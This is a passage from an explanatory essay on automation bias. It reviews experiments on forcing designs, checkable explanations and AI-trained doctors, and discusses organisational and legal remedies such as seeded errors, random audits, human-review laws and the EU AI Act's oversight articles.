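| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
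| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row is an estimate from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Forcing seems to have raised accuracy by 19 points on that quarter and lowered it by about five points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) also reports that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions in this experiment. Forcing could still be worthwhile where following wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting good advice. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI did much better than those with a forcing design.

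The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to waiting. Deciding first also takes a lot of time, because the user has to do the whole task before the machine can help. Even a 30-second wait adds more than eight hours of staff time per 1,000 outputs.

Users dislike these designs, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. They found the system more complex with forcing, but their average ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower, and not significantly so. The stronger evidence is a correlation showing that, when the AI was wrong, people tended to do worse with the systems they liked and trusted more.

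Forcing worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their rate of picking the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%, while the fall from 50% to 37% among everyone else was not significant. But they were also the group that liked forcing significantly less than the simpler designs, rating it 3.44 out of five against 3.75. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would reduce the effort and annoyance, but the software would need to predict which cases those are.

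### Explanations that are cheap to check

When a program explains its answer, people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent and do not examine the reasoning, although in theory the explanation should help them spot flaws. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more.

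Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people ignore many explanations because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a passage to answer a question gains little from an equally long explanation of the AI's answer. On this view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes an error much easier to find.

One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so checking it took far less work than solving a large maze.

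In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest size, 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path followed fewer wrong suggestions. Their overall accuracy also rose, which suggests they were not just rejecting more of the AI's answers. The researchers had not planned that accuracy analysis, however.

A second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information but were harder to check, and people given them followed wrong suggestions about as often as people given no explanation. In a third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. With so few people, that result is still compatible with up to about 18% of users following at least one.

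Incentives also mattered. The 114 people who worked on the hardest mazes followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. The effect of the larger reward resembles that of being accountable for accuracy.

Every wrong answer in these experiments came with a visible sign of the error, but a language model's explanation rarely includes one. A chatbot can support a false answer with a fluent argument that has no obvious gap. A link that opens a source at the relevant sentence is closer to the highlighted path, because a lawyer can compare that sentence with the chatbot's claim in seconds. Checking three paragraphs of reasoning might take her as long as researching the question herself. But the link would not show her that the chatbot had left out a more recent case,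 so she could still make an omission error.

### AI literacy among doctors

AI literacy courses try to stop people from overestimating AI by teaching them how it fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

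Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors had twenty hours of training, but bad advice still worsened their reasoning. Those who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for the quality of their reasoning, while those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases where everyone had sound advice, the second group would have averaged about 62% on the other three.

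The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. The 14-point gap may also overstate automation bias, since the doctors given wrong recommendations also lost the help of correct ones. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored all three errors would have had to diagnose those cases unaided, and might have scored below 84.9%. Separating automation bias from the loss of correct advice would require a third group with no AI.

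Another trial in Pakistan included a group without a language model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 trained doctors scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. The two trials' scores are not strictly comparable, but they make it plausible that much of the 14-point gap came from doctors losing the model's help.

That second trial also found signs of under-reliance. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so the doctors would have done better on average by copying its answers. They may have consulted it too little, asked it poor questions or rejected good advice. A course that only made them more suspicious of the model would probably have lowered their scores.

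A newer trial tested cues shown while doctors were making decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

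This is promising, but the doctors may have just followed the traffic light without thinking any more carefully than before, which would leave them unprotected when it wrongly showed green. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the case ratings, so it cannot show which one helped. The 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong recommendations, so some of the gain on wrong ones could have come from doctors rejecting more recommendations overall, including right ones.

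Students who have had a lecture on AI's limits may notice that a chatbot has changed their minds without knowing whether the change was for the better. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students such a lecture, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. Every student attended the lecture, so the study cannot show whether it helped.

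### The case for epistemic friction

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that designers should sometimes make a machine's advice harder to accept. They call this epistemic friction and propose two forms. A reflection machine prompts users to think critically about a recommendation, perhaps by showing a doctor the question "Which finding would change your mind?" A defeater warns that a particular output may be wrong and makes the user examine other evidence before deciding.

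Jovchevski and colleagues argue partly on moral grounds. They describe a radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. He can see that it has spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both of which suggest cancer. If he sends the patient home because the software is usually right, his reason concerns the software's record, not this patient. They think this defeats the purpose of involving a human in a high-stakes decision, which is to have someone weigh the reasons in the individual case.

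One objection is that deferring to the software may save more patients. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 85%, on a yes-or-no question where their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is right 77% of the time. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that people can reasonably keep trusting a system after an occasional error, but not if they persistently ignore evidence against it.

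The 77% is an average over all disagreements, and spiky edges in a heavy smoker may be strong enough evidence to reverse the odds. Friction is therefore most useful if it makes the radiologist look at such evidence, and it will make his decisions worse if it only encourages him to prefer his own opinion.

Friction also takes time, and Jovchevski and colleagues recommend it only for tasks without severe time pressure. A missile crew, for example, could not stop to answer a reflective question. Defeaters also produce false alarms. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, and a defeater flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, only one warning in twelve is correct, so users would soon have good reason to dismiss the warnings.

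### How long the effects last

The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes and the maze experiments about 20, while the doctors in the 2025 trial had 75 minutes for their cases. None of these studies followed people for months, and few studies do. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking users over time, partly because the results of advice may take days or weeks to appear.

A longer study could show that an intervention works less well than it first appeared to. For example, a clerk who must enter her own answer before seeing the program's may start typing the first number that comes to mind. It could also show benefits that a short experiment misses. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the skills they need to judge it, so a doctor who always makes her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's may be better at catching errors after a year.

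The effect of failure training is especially likely to fade, because ordinary work provides a new run of good results. The trainee who saw two failures in ten exercises first estimated an error rate of 25%. If she then sees 588 correct outputs in a row and keeps updating her estimate, it falls to 3/600, or 0.5%. On the earlier figures, a £2 check no longer seemed worthwhile at that rate. At 100 invoices a day, reaching it would take about six working days.

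## What organisations and lawmakers can change

The trainee who stops checking after six days of correct invoices needs to keep seeing failures. Her employer can supply them by adding deliberate errors to her real invoices and telling her that some are there. The share she catches also estimates her detection rate. Without that estimate, an employer who sees fewer error reports cannot tell whether the system has improved or the checking has got worse.

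### Threat image projection

Many airports already seed errors using threat image projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain that the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The machine records the share of projected threats that each screener catches. At many airports, screeners who score too low must, under EU rules, retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

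Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests, but a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on projections would be expected to find it in about 85%. This is good evidence that seeded errors can distinguish careful checkers from careless ones.

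However, screeners scored higher on projections than on real items, so projection scores overstate how many real threats they catch. Some projections are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. The scores also leave out false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would get 100%. And if the only threats screeners meet are projections, they may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it projected nothing.

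Projections may also help screeners find real threats, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, and they hardly ever reported a T that was not there. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved mainly at finding the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. A clerk who gets seeded errors in invoice amounts may therefore still overlook a changed bank account number. Searching for letters differs greatly from checking invoices, but the failure training described earlier also helped mainly with the kind of failure that trainees had experienced.

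### Estimating the errors nobody reported

An office can use its detection rate to correct its error reports. If it chooses which outputs to check at random, then

estimated errors = reported errors ÷ (share checked × detection rate).

Suppose an office produces 10,000 outputs a month, checks a fifth of them and reports 30 errors. It also plants 50 known errors among the outputs it checks, and staff catch 25 of them, a detection rate of 50%. The estimated total is 30 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) = 300 errors, or 3% of outputs, ten times the reported rate of 0.3%.

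Fifty seeds give only a rough estimate. Catching 25 of them is compatible, at the 95% level, with a detection rate of about 36% to 64%, which puts the number of errors between about 230 and 420. Even the lower figure is more than seven times what the office reported. If the seeds are easier to spot than real errors, as at the airport, the estimate will be too low. If the true detection rate were 40%, for example, there would be 375 errors.

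Judging individuals takes far more seeds. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

In the first six months of the airport data, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, before a score affects anyone's job. By the formula, a reliability of 0.9 takes nearly four times as many projections. In the last six months, average scores had risen to around 90%, which left little room to tell screeners apart, so reaching it would have taken 728 projections, more than any screener saw. An office with 50 seeds a month can estimate how well its checkers do as a group, but it should not discipline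 an individual checker for missing three.

An office that seeds refusals to test its checkers also has to withdraw every seed they miss before anyone acts on it, because a seeded refusal could otherwise turn into a real letter to a claimant. Airports don't need this safeguard, since a projected gun disappears from the screen.

### Random audits

An audit can estimate the error rate without relying on the usual checkers. The auditor takes a random sample of all outputs, including those that staff accepted without a check, and works out the right answer from the original evidence before looking at the machine's. If a sample of 300 from 10,000 outputs contains nine errors, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 5.6%.

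Small samples are much less useful when errors are rare. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no errors. The auditor can take more cases from groups where errors are likely, such as handwritten invoices, and adjust for the oversampling when estimating the overall error rate.

The auditor must also have independent evidence. Australia's Ombudsman had little when he reported on Robodebt. Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' health records as well as the software's scores, and their findings led the manufacturer to work on a better prediction target. That case shows that an audit can lead to a repair, but the general argument for random audits comes from sampling theory, not from trials that compare organisations with and without them.

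### Equal scrutiny of overrides and acceptances

In the earlier example, requiring a written reason only for overrides raised the benefits officer's threshold from 55% to 70%. If her manager instead requires one for a random tenth of all decisions, the extra work is equally likely whether she accepts or overrides, and her threshold returns to 55%. The manager also learns from the acceptances, where most of the missed errors are.

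Scrutiny is equal only if overrides and accepted outputs have the same chance of being reviewed. Suppose officers override 500 outputs and accept 9,500. A manager who reviews 100 of each will get good estimates of both kinds of mistake, but each override is then 19 times as likely to be reviewed, and officers will notice. Reviewing 2% of each removes this difference but includes only ten overrides, too few for a good estimate. A large office could use the equal-percentage sample for staff appraisals and study additional overrides with the officers' names removed.

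The case for this reform rests mostly on argument. The experiments in which people made fewer errors when held accountable for their accuracy offer some indirect support, but they did not test the effect of treating overrides and acceptances the same way.

### Time to review and authority to stop

Airport screening also provides some evidence on protected time. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a stretch, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a field study in which screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer projected threats after ten minutes. The drop was 2% at first but grew faster as the shift went on. These findings support regular breaks, but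 they do not show how long a benefits officer needs for each file.

An employer can at least set a quota that leaves enough time for the review it expects. The officer with 40 files a day had 12 minutes for each. If she is to spend 36 minutes on each of two doubtful files, she has 408 minutes left, enough for 34 others, so her quota should fall from 40 to 36.

Overriding individual outputs is a poor answer to a fault that affects thousands of cases, so somebody needs the authority to stop the whole system, as Toyota workers could stop the production line. A rule agreed in advance makes stopping it easier, because nobody has to risk their career on a hunch. Suppose an office audits 100 outputs a month from a system that normally errs in 1% of cases, and suspends it if five or more are wrong. At the normal error rate, the rule would lead the office to suspend the system by chance in about one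 month in 290. If the error rate rose to 6%, the office would suspend it in 72% of months.

Toyota's experience suggests that giving staff the authority to stop an automated system is workable, but it is a case history from factories, where a stopped line costs money and rarely hurts anyone. Suspending a benefits system could leave people without food, so the office running it would need a manual process ready to take over.

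### Limits on what vendors may claim

A claim of "99.9% accuracy" is of little use to a buyer who does not know what the maker tested. Regulators could require the maker to state the task, the kind of cases, the number of tests and the errors found. Large buyers can already put the same demands into a contract and make the vendor pay for a test on the buyer's own documents.

Legal action is slow. California's regulator took until December 2025 to rule against claims that Tesla was making in May 2021. It is also unclear how much honest claims would change behaviour, since the inflated figure in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments made little difference to how people used the aid. Honest claims may matter more because they help managers decide which systems to buy and how many checkers to keep.

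### The required human reviewer

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions usually require a person to review them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that take this approach. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having a clerk click "approve". Others require that officials remain free to depart from the output. The strictest call for "meaningful" review, but none define the term.

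Green's first objection is that most research shows people cannot oversee automated tools effectively. London police officers who reviewed matches from a live face-recognition system judged about three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often override the recommendations of risk-assessment tools, but frequently to detain people whom the tool would release. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

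The evidence on racial disparity is strong, because it compares people with equal scores. It is harder to show that the judges' detentions were mistakes in general, since nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. A judge may also have known something the tool did not take into account.

Green's second objection is that the promise of human review makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory. There is no reason to use the score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, and in that case its errors matter and the court should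 have examined its accuracy more closely.

Some official guidance tries to prevent rubber-stamping by treating a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. This is the reverse of naviHealth's target but has a similar flaw, because reviewers may agree often only because the system is rarely wrong. Green adds that if reviewers must often override a system, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

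He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in a written report before using it in important decisions. The report would have to give evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human review works. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not proceed without approval. Such a rule might have exposed Robodebt's income averaging, which officials left out of the proposal that went to Cabinet. But officials who are willing to mislead ministers may also mislead the public, so someone independent would have to check the report.

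### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent a system's errors can still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this role to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human, who had only limited control over it.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission said that without human failures the accident would have been minor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it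 from another tank, which stayed full while the cooling water drained away. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe.

The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish's argument does not clear them, but it shows that blaming them alone would leave the next crew with the same control room. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

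### When review works

Human review has sometimes succeeded. Green cites a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues on child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and the staff overrode many of them. They had other information about the families and could depart from the score, though the county required a supervisor's approval.

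This result bears on Green's hardest argument, that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask those same people to judge the predictions. A reviewer can be useful even if she is less accurate than the machine overall, provided she has evidence that the machine lacks and enough time to consider it. For example, an officer who saw only Robodebt's averaged figure could not have corrected it, however conscientious she was.

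Review is therefore worth requiring where the reviewer has time, information and power, and the employer can show that she catches errors. Defining "meaningful" review by the share of deliberately planted errors that a reviewer catches would give courts a test they could apply. Where the reviewer sees only what the machine used, her signature adds delay and a false sense of security. Green accepts that better design could improve human review, but raises a political objection that high detection rates would not resolve: even perfect review would not justify a system with an unjust purpose, such as some kinds of surveillance.

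### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. It divides this work between the providers who develop a system and the deployers who use it.

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, police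 and border authorities can be exempt where this is disproportionate under the law, so the rule might not help in a case like Detroit's.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a serious risk. They must normally keep its logs for at least six months.

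In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's division of duties between providers and deployers does not match the causes of automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many files each officer handles and who is responsible for mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Article 26 as obliging deployers to address the causes they control, though the article does not mention the bias.

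They also worry that awareness is a weak goal. A provider might add a warning to the manual and consider the duty met, although a warning did little to help Skitka's students. Providers might also overcorrect and design systems that encourage people to reject good outputs, since the Act does not mention the opposite bias.

A breach would also be hard to prove, because one wrong decision cannot establish that a reviewer was biased towards the machine. A court would probably need an expert to examine the working conditions and records. If an officer approved 200 refusals at four seconds each, for example, the expert could conclude from the logs that she had not read the files.

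Sometimes it is unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats results as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, so the result counts as unfair. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a reviewer who accepted the result might have deferred to the machine or sensibly judged that the sample was too small.

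None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how providers can comply. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias. The standards could, for instance, require providers to include a way to seed errors so that deployers can measure whether their oversight works.

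### Choosing between levers

Some causes of overtrust are much easier to change than others. A manager can drop a target for agreeing with automated outputs this week, but nobody controls the popular belief that machines are objective. Schools and journalists can influence that belief, though probably only over decades. Scandals change it faster but may replace overtrust with undertrust. The belief is also a doubtful first target because there is only weak evidence that it makes people follow wrong outputs.

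The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Lever | Cause it targets | Who controls it | Speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Clean records that hide missed errors | Employers, regulators | Months | Good for measuring detection, limited for improving it |
| Independent random audits | Errors that nobody reports | Employers, regulators | Months | Sound statistics and some case histories |
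| Equal scrutiny of overrides and acceptances | Unequal effort and blame | Employers | Weeks | Mostly argument |
| Protected review time | Quotas and fatigue | Employers | Weeks, if they can pay for it | Some from airport screening, little from offices |
| Authority to stop the system | Faults that a machine does not report | Employers, system makers | Months | Case histories, mainly Toyota |
| Failure training | A user's run of good results | Employers | Weeks, with regular repetition | Small experiments with narrow effects |
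| Interfaces that make errors easy to see | The effort of checking | System makers | Months | Good in short experiments, untested over months |
| Limits on vendors' claims | Undeserved reputation | Regulators, courts, large buyers | Months by contract, years by law | Good for expectations, weak for behaviour |
| Required human review | Decisions that no person examines | Legislatures | Years | Poor unless reviewers have time, information and power |
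| Disclosure of fault records in court | The presumption that computers work | Legislatures, court rule-makers | Years | Strong case histories, no trials |
| Public education | Belief in machine objectivity | Nobody directly | Decades | Weak |
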